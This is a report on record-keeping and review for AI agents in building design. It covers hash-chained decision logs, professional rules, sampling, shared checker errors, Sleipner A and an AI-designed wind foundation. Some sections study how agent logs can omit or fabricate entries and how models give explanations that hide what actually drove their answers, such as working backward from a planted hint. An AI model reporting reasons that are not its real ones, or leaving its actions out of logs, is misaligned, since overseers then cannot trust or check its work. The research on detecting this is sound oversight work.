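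The EU has also postponed and narrowed the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date does not have to meet the new duties until its design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald notes an exception for infrastructure systems used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

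The same regulation moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The articles it must carry over include those on logging and oversight but not Article 26, so it is unclear whether firms that use AI-controlled machines will have to appoint competent overseers. The guidelines could also change before the Commission adopts the final version, which it planned to do by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy (2026). They are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

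Article 4 of the Act already applies to an ordinary design office, because it covers any organisation that uses AI in its work, whatever the risk class. It used to require a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026 it has required employers only to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

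## Audit trails and agent decision logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but as Zhao points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute. Suppose the clinic's upper floor sags a year after the building opens and the owner wants to know why. The engineer of record may remember little more than approving a table of beams, so investigators would have to rely on the firm's audit trail. The decision log is the part of that trail that records the agent's choices, their inputs and the reasons the agent gave.

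### Four kinds of record

An audit trail for AI-assisted engineering can hold four kinds of record:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it | What they can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did: files read, programs run, settings, results | Whether the agent modelled the beam's ends as free to rotate, and which sections it tried | Why it did so, or whether it also did things that nobody logged |
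| What it worked from: data, and versions of the model and other software | Whether the agent used an outdated brief, or a solver with a known bug | Whether the inputs were right for this building |
| What reasons it gave | How the agent justified its choice to the engineer | Whether those reasons caused the choice |
| What the human decided, and why | Who approved the beam, when, and after what checks | What that person understood, or whether they really did the checks |

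Suppose the architect's brief first specified an office above the beam, and a later revision changed it to a store for paper records, which would put a much heavier load on the beam. If the agent read the old revision, its log of actions would show a correct calculation for the wrong load. Investigators would find the mistake only if the firm had also recorded which revision the agent used.

Approvals are easy to record badly. Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of an approval. The confirmation shows only that somebody clicked a button under a certain account. Zhao therefore wants each approval to specify exactly what it covers and a system outside the agent's control to record it. At the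 clinic, the approval would identify the beam section and the calculation file. Otherwise the agent could change the section afterwards and the approval would still seem to apply.

Researchers who design these logs disagree about whether to keep the agent's reasons. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose storing eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which safety rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, which data and which software versions the agent used, and which other agent, if any, requested it. They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between model versions, can raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be covered by a supplier's contract that forbids customers to log it. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a summary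 for each decision that includes the agent's plan, the alternatives it rejected, its sources, its tool calls and a signature. A structural engineer would probably want the rejected alternatives, since a section that nearly passed shows how much margin the chosen one has. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on artificial workloads and a coding agent, but Raza and colleagues haven't yet tested their summary in use.

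### A log of one beam

A log is useful in a dispute only if nobody could have edited it without detection. Programmers make edits visible with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

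In a hash chain, each log entry's hash is computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, so the invented log below uses a toy hash, which is the last three digits of the previous hash times 31 plus the figure in the new entry. The chain starts from zero, so the first entry, 12, has the hash 012. The second entry is 240, so its hash is 12 × 31 + 240 = 612. The third is 65, which gives 612 × 31 + 65 = 19,037 and a hash of 037.

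| Entry | Figure | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if the load becomes 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load, from the architect's first brief: 12 kilonewtons per metre | 12 | 012 | 016 |
| 2. Code clause: sag no more than span/240, or 42 mm | 240 | 612 | 736 |
| 3. Solver run on a section 300 mm deep: sag 65 mm | 65 | 037 | 881 |
| 4. Rejected section, 300 mm deep: sags too much | 300 | 447 | 611 |
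| 5. Chosen section, 400 mm deep: sag 37 mm | 400 | 257 | 341 |
| 6. Engineer approves the 400 mm section; hand calculation also gives 37 mm | 37 | 004 | 608 |

Under the revised brief, the load should have been 16 kilonewtons per metre, which makes the chosen beam sag by about 50 mm, well over the limit. After the complaint, someone at the firm changes the first entry from 12 to 16 so that the agent seems to have used the right brief. If they change nothing else, anyone who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 016 where the log has 012. If they correct that fingerprint too, the second one no longer matches, because 16 × 31 + 240 gives 736 and the log has 612. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every fingerprint, including the last, which changes from 004 to 608.

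A client who received the final fingerprint on the day the firm issued the drawings would see that 608 is wrong. But if nobody outside the firm has a trusted copy, the rewritten chain passes every test. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, accepts the same limit: if someone with full access rewrites the whole log, others can detect it only by comparing the latest hash with an outside copy. (The toy version has a further weakness. It has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could adjust another entry until the chain ended in 004 again. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which rules this out in practice.)

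The outside copy can be kept in several places. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists timestamping services and public append-only logs as alternatives to a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of anchoring 100,000 log events on a blockchain at $2.30, but say it is worth doing mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. An engineering firm and its client could name one in the contract they sign before work starts. More simply, the firm could print the final hash on the sealed drawings, since the town's building department keeps a copy anyway.

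If the chain matches the trusted hash, nobody has changed those entries since the firm sent that hash outside. A match is not evidence that the design is right. An agent that wrongly modelled the beam's ends as clamped would log a sag of 13 mm for the 300 mm section and choose that section, and the chain would still match the trusted hash.

### Entries that never reached the log

An intact hash chain does not prove that a log is complete, because a hash can cover only what was recorded. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the programs that run agents, which call tools for the model and also write the log. They added a hash chain to one such program and made it falsify its own log. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the program left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence that the model never wrote.

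They also examined 16 programs of this type and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program. Logs can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the program rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of its 28 logs in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made. Across all the programs tested, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

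Dai and colleagues propose that a separate system keep a second log outside the agent's control. Software compared the two logs to find entries that were missing from the agent's version or made up. On runs with a model they hadn't used when developing the method, the software caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

Engineering firms may already have records that could serve as a second log. If a finite element program's own list shows eleven runs for a beam but the agent's log shows nine, the engineer can ask about the two runs missing from the agent's log. The agent may have tried different support conditions until the beam passed. Zhao distinguishes between disproving a claim and proving it. One well-documented exception is enough to disprove the claim that an engineer approved every beam before the firm issued the drawings. Proving the claim takes an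 independent record that would have shown any exception. If a necessary record is missing, an auditor should call the claim undecidable rather than false.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be convincing without describing what caused the model's choice. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that these steps often leave out what drove the answer. In one case, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. The same model added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised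 pattern, but when researchers asked how it had done so, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Researchers usually test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. In an early test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of cases in their thinking text but in only 28.6% in their answers. A firm that keeps only the agent's final report therefore loses the more informative text. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave this text out, and some suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

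Agents get much of their information from files and other programs, and the problem seems to be worse with those sources. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's opinions or expertise. They put identically worded clues in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the clue, all 15 models were less likely to have written down the decision to follow it if the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

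These tests use multiple-choice questions and matters of opinion, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem. The written steps of a long structural calculation may be more trustworthy, because a model can't easily do the calculation without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also concludes that the influence of the written steps depends on how hard the task is. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds a more visible failure, in which agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. In the beam log, this failure would appear as a sag of 65 mm, a limit of 42 mm and a decision to use the section anyway, which a careful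 reader would catch.

An engineer checking a single beam has less need to know why the agent chose it. Suppose the agent picked a 400 mm section because an old project file in the same folder used one, and then wrote that a 300 mm section sagged too much. The engineer can test that statement with the handbook formula and will find it true. The 400 mm beam is adequate for the load in the log, whatever led the agent to it. The real reason matters when something has gone wrong and the firm needs to know whether it will happen again. An agent that copies old projects will sooner or later copy a beam designed for a lighter load, and engineers can't foresee that from a log of plausible reasons. The firm could learn more by removing the old file and running the agent again to see whether the choice changes.

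### Logs that nobody reads

The clinic's agent tried 5,000 floor layouts overnight and logged six entries for each, 30,000 in all. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 83 hours. Engineers won't do that for a routine job, so the log will probably go unread until something fails.

Search is more useful if the log has a fixed structure. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared queries on labelled fields with ordinary text search in simulated incidents. All results from the structured queries were relevant. With text search, 1.3% of the results were relevant in a search for safety checks the system had run, and 7.7% were relevant in a search for tasks one agent had passed to another.

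People and AI models can learn a lot from reading a log but can't easily tell whether it is accurate. In the study by Dai and colleagues, three AI models used the logs to identify the fault that a coding agent had been fixing in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. But when the researchers altered one item in each log, panels of human readers flagged only 37% of the altered logs, and 10% of the unaltered ones. The best AI reader flagged about half of the altered logs. Giving the AI readers the second log hardly improved their answers, although software that compared the two logs line by line caught nearly every alteration. A firm would do better to automate the comparison and give people a short list of mismatches, warnings and assumptions to judge.

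### What surveyors must write down

Surveyors now have some of the most detailed rules. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) is a professional body whose members value property, inspect buildings and estimate construction costs. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It covers AI output with a "material impact" on a surveying service, such as a summary that a surveyor relies on in a report. If surveyors decide that their use of AI will have such an impact, they must record that decision and their reasons.

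Firms must keep a register of AI systems that gives each system's purpose, date of first use and next review date. They must also keep a risk register covering bias, wrong output, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and what happens to data that staff enter. Those who decide how the firm uses AI must review the risks at least every quarter. Before buying a system, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as training data and liability, and record the resulting risk if the supplier doesn't answer.

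The most demanding rule applies to individual outputs. Suppose the clinic's cost consultant uses AI to measure the steel from the drawings. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise a written decision on whether that figure is reliable, and must accept responsibility for its use. The decision has to set out the assumptions, the main concerns and the reason for each, whether anything could reduce them, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A useful decision might note that the AI could have missed beams shown only on a detail sheet, and that the surveyor counted one bay by hand. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, writing for RICS, say that this isn't new work, because surveyors already had a duty to judge what they rely on. Still, a surveyor who has to write concerns down has to identify some. But the standard doesn't prohibit surveyors from asking a language model to draft the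 concerns, and a firm could paste the same paragraph into every file.

A firm must tell its clients in writing, before the work starts, when and why it will use AI. The contract must explain how clients can contest the use of AI, seek redress and, where possible, opt out. Clients may well use these terms, because their views on AI differ. Paul Beeston of the consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall told RICS that some want their surveyors to adopt it faster, while others insist on keeping it off their projects.

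### What Newfoundland's engineers must keep

PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* in May 2026. The guideline requires "auditable records" of the tools used (including their version and source), the part AI played in the work, the checks the engineer made, and the sources behind any AI-assisted analysis. This goes further than North Carolina's general instruction to keep detailed records.

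The evidence PEGNL expects from an engineer depends on the tool. For a model built in-house, the engineer must be able to show where the data came from, how they checked the data and the results, and how a qualified professional reviewed and applied them. For a commercial language model, whose training data is usually secret, PEGNL asks instead for evidence that the supplier is reputable and that the tool suits the task. If the tool looks up documents, the engineer must record and assess those too. Because outsiders can see less of how a commercial model works, PEGNL expects more human review and independent verification of its output. This is sensible, but elsewhere the guideline lets engineers verify output by "traditional methods or professional judgment", and a claim of professional judgement in a log is very hard to check.

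Engineers must tell clients when AI materially influences the work, although NSPE's ethics board was inconsistent on this point. If someone complains about an engineer, PEGNL's complaints committee will consider the engineer's evidence when it decides whether their conduct met professional standards. An engineer who carefully checked a clinic's beams but kept no record could have trouble proving that they did so.

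The two sets of rules cover the four kinds of record unevenly:

| Record | RICS standard | PEGNL guideline |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | No log of steps | The part AI played, but no log of steps |
| What it worked from | Register of systems with purpose and dates | Tool, version, source, and references to the data used |
| What reasons it gave | Not required | Not required |
| What the human decided, and why | Written reliability decision by a named surveyor | Checks made and evidence of professional oversight |

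Both bodies emphasise the human's decision most, which suits tools that answer one request at a time. Neither would require a firm to keep the agent's beam log, so investigators could have a signed statement that the output was reliable but be unable to check how the agent modelled the supports.

### How much a dip sample can reveal

When AI produces outputs in bulk, the RICS standard requires firms to check random "dip samples" at regular intervals, but doesn't expect a written decision on each output. Firms remain accountable for all of them. The standard sets no sample size, though the law firm CMS says in *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) that sampling norms may emerge as the profession gains experience.

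If a share p of a large batch is wrong and a surveyor checks n outputs at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong output is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 50 has only a 39.5% chance of including an error, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. The surveyor would need to sample 299 outputs for a 95% chance.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If they recognise only half, p effectively falls from 1% to 0.5%. A sample of 50 then reveals an error 22% of the time, and the surveyor needs a sample of 598 for a 95% chance of finding one. Dip samples are therefore a poor warning of deskilling, because they look cleaner as reviewers lose the ability to spot errors. A manager who sees the reported error rate fall from 1% to 0.5% can't tell from that figure alone whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have got worse at spotting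 errors.

Sampling also estimates the error rate of a batch without correcting the errors outside the sample. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a sample of 299 will include three of them on average. The other 97 stay in use unless the firm traces what caused the three errors and looks for the same fault elsewhere.

A firm can combine small samples over time. If it checks 50 outputs a month, it will have checked 300 after six months, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one error if 1% of outputs contain errors. But this works only if the AI system stays the same throughout, and suppliers update their models often. PEGNL requires engineers to record the version of each tool, whereas the RICS register doesn't explicitly ask for it. Without a record of the version, a firm may combine samples from two different systems.

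### Early signs of compliance

Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) report two RICS surveys from the first quarter of 2026, with 3,148 responses worldwide. In construction, 43% of respondents said their organisation was not yet aligned with the standard, including 26% who didn't know it existed. In commercial property the figures were 32% and 19%. Only 14% in construction and 22% in commercial property described their organisation as strongly or fully aligned. The largest group in both sectors said their organisation was partly aligned or had just begun.

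The standard took effect near the end of that quarter, so the low figures are unsurprising. Respondents also assessed their own organisations, and nobody checked whether those claiming alignment had any written reliability decisions on file.

Stockdale, Miah and McCaffrey (2026) write that their firm, the British construction consultancy McBains, has added the AI risks to its central risk register, reviews them quarterly with staff it calls AI champions, and checks AI-assisted work before it reaches clients. They also point out that firms have no formal way to confirm that they comply. Nobody seems to have published figures on compliance with Newfoundland's guideline.

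### What records cost

A thorough log gathers confidential material, such as a client's drawings, budget and floor plans, in one place. RICS forbids firms to upload private data to an AI system without written consent, and a log of what the agent read can expose the same data a second time. Technical measures reduce the risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. The *aiAuthZ* system can erase the content of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the firm can delete personal data without breaking the hash chain.

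The log itself needs little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds 512 bytes per event, so the clinic's 30,000 entries would take about 15 megabytes. The files behind the log take up much more space, and some of what investigators would need can't be stored. A clinic may stand for fifty years, but the supplier could retire the AI model within a few. The firm would then have an exact record of which version the agent used but could not run it again.

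Logs of human decisions also record how people work. Timestamps showing that an engineer approved forty beams in six minutes are valuable evidence after a failure, and they could persuade a manager to allow more time for review. The manager could also use them to push slower reviewers to keep up. Engineers who know this may leave a calculation open for a few minutes before approving it, to make the review look longer, and the record would then be useless both as evidence and for managing workloads. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to settle the claim in question, with limits on who can see them and for how long.

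The hardest conflict is between keeping records for legal defence and keeping them for learning. Stockdale and colleagues advise firms to document their compliance to protect themselves against future investigations, and CMS expects the RICS standard to provide benchmarks in negligence claims. Firms therefore have good reason to keep defensive records. But a surveyor who expects a hostile lawyer to read the file has a reason to write "reviewed and found reliable" and leave out the doubt about the detail sheet, which is what a colleague would most need to know next time. Firms could copy the errors they find, without names, into a separate collection for training juniors. A court might still order them to hand it over in a lawsuit, so some firms will prefer not to record the errors.

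## Independent review and open review

A reviewer with a complete audit trail can still miss an error if they would have made the same one. Suppose the clinic's engineer of record and the colleague who checks the drawings both learned from the same senior engineer that vibration never matters in small buildings. Neither will ask whether the floor bounces, however carefully they work. A second check adds most when the two people's mistakes are independent, meaning that an error the designer misses is no more likely to be missed by the checker as a result.

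| Kind of check | Why it may catch what the designer missed | What the checker may share with the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The designer comes back after a break or uses a second method | The designer's own beliefs about the building |
| Colleague's check | Another person brings different experience | The firm's software, templates and deadline |
| Independent review by an outside engineer or certifier | The reviewer doesn't answer to the designer's employer and can start a fresh analysis | The building code, popular software and the documents the designer supplied |
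| Automated review by fixed rules or AI | A program applies the same tests to every item without tiring | The input data, the choice of tests and sometimes the AI model |
| Open review by anyone | Many people with different training and motives can look | Gaps in whatever the project published |

If a designer's model contains a wrong support condition, a certifier who reruns the same file will get the same wrong answer, even with no reason to please the designer. British rules therefore require engineers from a separate organisation to reanalyse the most complex highway bridges without using the designer's calculations. This also protects them from anchoring on the designer's figures.

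### Errors that designer and checker share

Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of the errors in a set of calculations. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Now suppose both rely on the same AI model, and 20% of the errors are of a kind that this model never recognises. To catch 70% overall, each must catch 87.5% of the rest. The share that gets past both is then

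0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

which is more than twice as high, although each checker is as good as before. Adding ten more checkers with the same model would never bring it below 20%.

People share blind spots too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

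A shared error can also come from a tool that both engineers trust. CROSS (2026), a British scheme for confidential safety reports, published a warning from someone who had found wrong data for a steel section in a structural analysis program's database. If the clinic's floor beam were that section, the engineer could recalculate its sag with the handbook formula and still get the wrong answer by taking the beam's stiffness from the same database. Looking up the stiffness in the steelmaker's printed tables would reveal the mistake.

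Using the same AI model to design and to check the work combines these problems. A second run can catch a random slip, because the model's answers vary, but it will probably repeat anything the model learned wrongly. A different model helps, but it may make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An engineering firm may also buy two products without knowing that both run on the same model. The California patent attorney who used one AI tool to review another's draft still filed invented citations.

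AI review can still be useful. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's unwritten rules without causing the failures that automated tools usually detect, and the simplest worked best. A checker that shares some of the designer's blind spots can still catch other errors, so it helps as long as the firm doesn't count it as a replacement for an independent one. The firm can make it more independent by giving it the architect's drawings and the soil report instead of the designer's model file, and by having it predict the answer before it sees the designer's.

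### How many errors design checks catch

Engineers have little data on how well their checks work. *Human error in structural reliability IV* reports a survey in which practising structural engineers checked wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame. The researchers had planted several errors in the calculations. They compared detection with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time the engineer spent, and concluded that existing models of checking were too simple.

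*Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) compares three kinds of check. The data on self-checking came from undergraduates who reassessed their own exam answers, while the data on detailed independent checks and quick overview checks came from a survey of practising engineers. Stewart and Melchers modelled how error size, time and experience affect each kind, but described the results as preliminary. An exam is also a poor stand-in for a design office, where people have more time and usually know the subject better.

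*Error control in member design* used a simulation instead, because researchers can't experiment on real buildings. It modelled the design of a sloping roof beam in a steel frame and found that two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. The most effective checks caught between 60% and 90% of errors. Two independent checks that each catch 60% would still miss 16% of errors, so the result presumably depends on most of the missed errors being too small to make the beam fail. It also depends on the two checks actually being independent. *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* had already questioned the assumption of independence in 1985.

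Studies of real errors have a different weakness, because they can include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) draws on interviews with engineers about 87 errors, of which 14 (16%) were found only in the field. The true share that got past the office may be higher than 16%, since the engineers couldn't describe errors nobody had noticed. In 39 cases one engineer had found a mistake in another's work, which is good evidence for having someone else check it. In the 1970s Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider examined about 800 structural failures and judged that the next person in the process could have caught roughly a third of the errors by reading the documents carefully, although errors are much easier to spot after a failure than before it.

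Nobody seems to have repeated the planted-error surveys with calculations written by AI. An engineering institution could do this in a few weeks by planting the same errors in calculations that look human-made and in others labelled as an AI agent's work.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 a crew was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord when one of its walls failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the 110-metre structure sank and imploded. Everyone on board escaped. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million. The firm that designed the base had hired Collins and Vecchio to work out why the wall failed.

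The wall formed one side of a narrow triangular shaft between the platform's large hollow cells. The shaft was open at the top and filled with water, which pressed outwards on its walls. The greatest danger was shear, the tendency of one part of a wall to slide past the next. Shear is largest near the wall's ends, where the finite element analysis divided the structure too inaccurately. According to a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the analysis underestimated the shear stresses by 47%. A formula from the Norwegian concrete code also overestimated how much shear the wall could resist. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water. It should have held 70 metres with the usual safety factor of 1.5, which required enough strength for 105 metres.

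A rough calculation suggests that either mistake alone would have let the wall pass. With the correct shear, the code formula still predicted no failure until 120 metres. With the correct strength but only 53% of the true shear, the predicted failure depth would have been about 65 ÷ 0.53, or 123 metres. An outside reviewer with a better computer model but the same code formula would therefore have approved the wall.

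The designers checked by hand only the locations that the software listed as critical, out of several thousand it tested under several hundred combinations of loads. Both errors made the ends of these walls look safe, so the software didn't list those locations. The project's expensive formal quality assurance didn't catch the errors either.

Collins and colleagues argue that simple hand calculations can give most of the important figures for any structure. The wall spans between its ends much like the clinic's floor beam, so each end carries about half the load. The pressure under 70 metres of seawater is roughly 700 kilonewtons per square metre, so a strip of wall one metre high has a shear force at each end of about 350 kilonewtons for every metre it spans. An engineer who compared that figure with the computer's would have seen that the computer's was far too low, but would still have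 needed to distrust the code formula to find the second error.

Correcting the software would have taken too long, because lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. So the engineers designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods they had used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier. They had finished the design, and the builders had completed most of the structure, before new computer results arrived. This was possible only because some people could still use the old methods. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) likewise recommends more teaching of basic structural mechanics.

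### An AI agent designs a floating wind foundation

In August 2026 a team led from Zhejiang University in China reported that an AI agent had designed a foundation for a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine, and that outside experts had approved the concept. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, call the system The AI Engineer. A language model directs ordinary engineering programs in four phases:

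1. It turns the owner's written requirements, the sea conditions and the relevant rules into a specification.
2. Starting from a published reference platform, one program removes steel where stresses are low and restores it where they are high. The system widens the resulting shape to suit a 20-megawatt turbine. A second program then adjusts the diameters and thicknesses to save weight, within limits on tilt, strength, vibration and fatigue. Simulation software called Zwind calculates how the platform behaves in wind and waves.
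3. The system produces drawings and a design report.
4. An "Automated Reviewer" scores the design and decides whether the search can stop.

If a program crashes or the design breaks a limit, the agent chooses a prepared remedy, such as a finer mesh or a shorter time step, and reruns the phase. A person can intervene between phases but doesn't have to.

The comparison design was TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration platform that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The agent's design used 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt instead of 278, a saving of 8.1%, or about 450 tonnes for the platform. Its estimated cost per kilowatt was also 8.1% lower. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are among the paper's authors, so the team knew the baseline well. But the agent's design is only a concept, and the system accounted for fabrication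 limits only approximately, through its prompts. Designing the welds and stiffeners could add back some of the saved steel. The agent's effort also isn't directly comparable with the work on TuQiang, because the agent started from an existing reference platform and about three person-months of preparation by engineers.

The team submitted the highest-scoring design to the China Classification Society, which sets and applies safety rules for ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the design rationale and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. The system had kept its logs, the input files for each solver and tamper-evident hashes, so the team could trace each question to the calculation behind the disputed figure. Yu and colleagues write that this sped up their answers substantially, but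 they give no timings. It was still a good use of an audit trail, because the team could use the outside experts' questions to choose which of the many entries to read.

The society then granted Approval in Principle, which confirms that a concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules. It doesn't replace approval of the detailed design, inspection during fabrication or final classification. Yu and colleagues want the human engineer who submits such a design to remain accountable for it, although under US rules for responsible charge that engineer would need to have directed the work from the start.

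### Whether the automated reviewer predicts regulators' judgement

Yu and colleagues also claim, on weak evidence, that their Automated Reviewer is a "faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". If this is true, the agent could screen thousands of designs without asking a regulator about each one.

The reviewer gives each design a score out of 100, made up of steel use (30%), cost (25%), and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life (15% each). A design passes with at least 85 overall and no part below 60. More than half the score therefore rewards low steel use and low cost, which a safety regulator isn't there to judge. A design with 60 for fatigue life and full marks for everything else would score 94 and pass. Other parts of the system enforce limits on strength and stability, so the agent can't simply remove steel until the score is high enough, but the team didn't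 compare those limits with regulators' judgement.

To test the reviewer, the team scored 11 existing floating wind projects twice, once with it and once under published rules from DNV, another classification society. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the team applied DNV's rules itself, so the "regulatory" scores are not a regulator's judgement. With only 11 projects, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

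The paper also reports "high agreement" for 89% of projects, meaning that both scores were at least 60 and no more than 15 points apart. No whole number of projects out of 11 gives 89%, since nine would be 82% and ten would be 91%. Eight out of nine projects would fit. So would 49 of the 55 individual scores (11 projects with five scores each), but that would be a percentage of scores, not projects. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of projects as "more than 11". The test also can't show whether the reviewer would stop a bad design, because the reference projects had already succeeded and included no rejected designs.

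The pass mark is also a strange way to predict approval. It is at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those projects would have failed it.

That leaves the one design the team submitted, which scored 91. If only half the designs above 85 deserved approval, a single submission would still succeed half the time. The team also revised the design in response to the society's questions, so the version the society approved wasn't quite the one the reviewer had passed. The team could test the reviewer better by sending the society designs from both above and below the pass mark, without their scores.

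The reviewer also inherits the designer's errors, because it takes its figures from the agent's results and runs no simulations. If Zwind underestimated a wave load, the score would be wrong too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that breaking waves and other extreme effects need tests in a wave basin or much heavier computation. As at Sleipner, software determines what reaches the experts. The society's three rounds of questions are better evidence for this design than the score of 91.

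### Proofs that a computer checks

Machine-checked proof is a kind of automated review that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A person or an AI system states a property in a formal language and writes out the steps that lead to it from agreed definitions. A small program called a kernel tests every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because the checker will reject any nonsense they invent and make them try again.

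A proof covers cases that nobody has tested. The clinic's 400-millimetre beam sags by 37 millimetres under 12 kilonewtons per metre, and the limit is 42 millimetres. Because sag rises in proportion to load, the beam stays within the limit for every load between 0 and 12 kilonewtons per metre. But the revised brief needed 16 kilonewtons per metre, and the floor would sag too much under that load even though the proof would still be valid.

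Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent use of the method. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic took existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it large amounts of random input, and restated what each test looks for as a property that must hold for every possible input. Its model Claude wrote the proofs. They cover 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, for any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, which would take 57 years without a break at ten seconds a line. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared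 fixes for them.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of one type of processor, so they don't cover faults in real hardware. The property is also modest, since a program that calculated the wrong sag for a beam and then exited normally would satisfy it.

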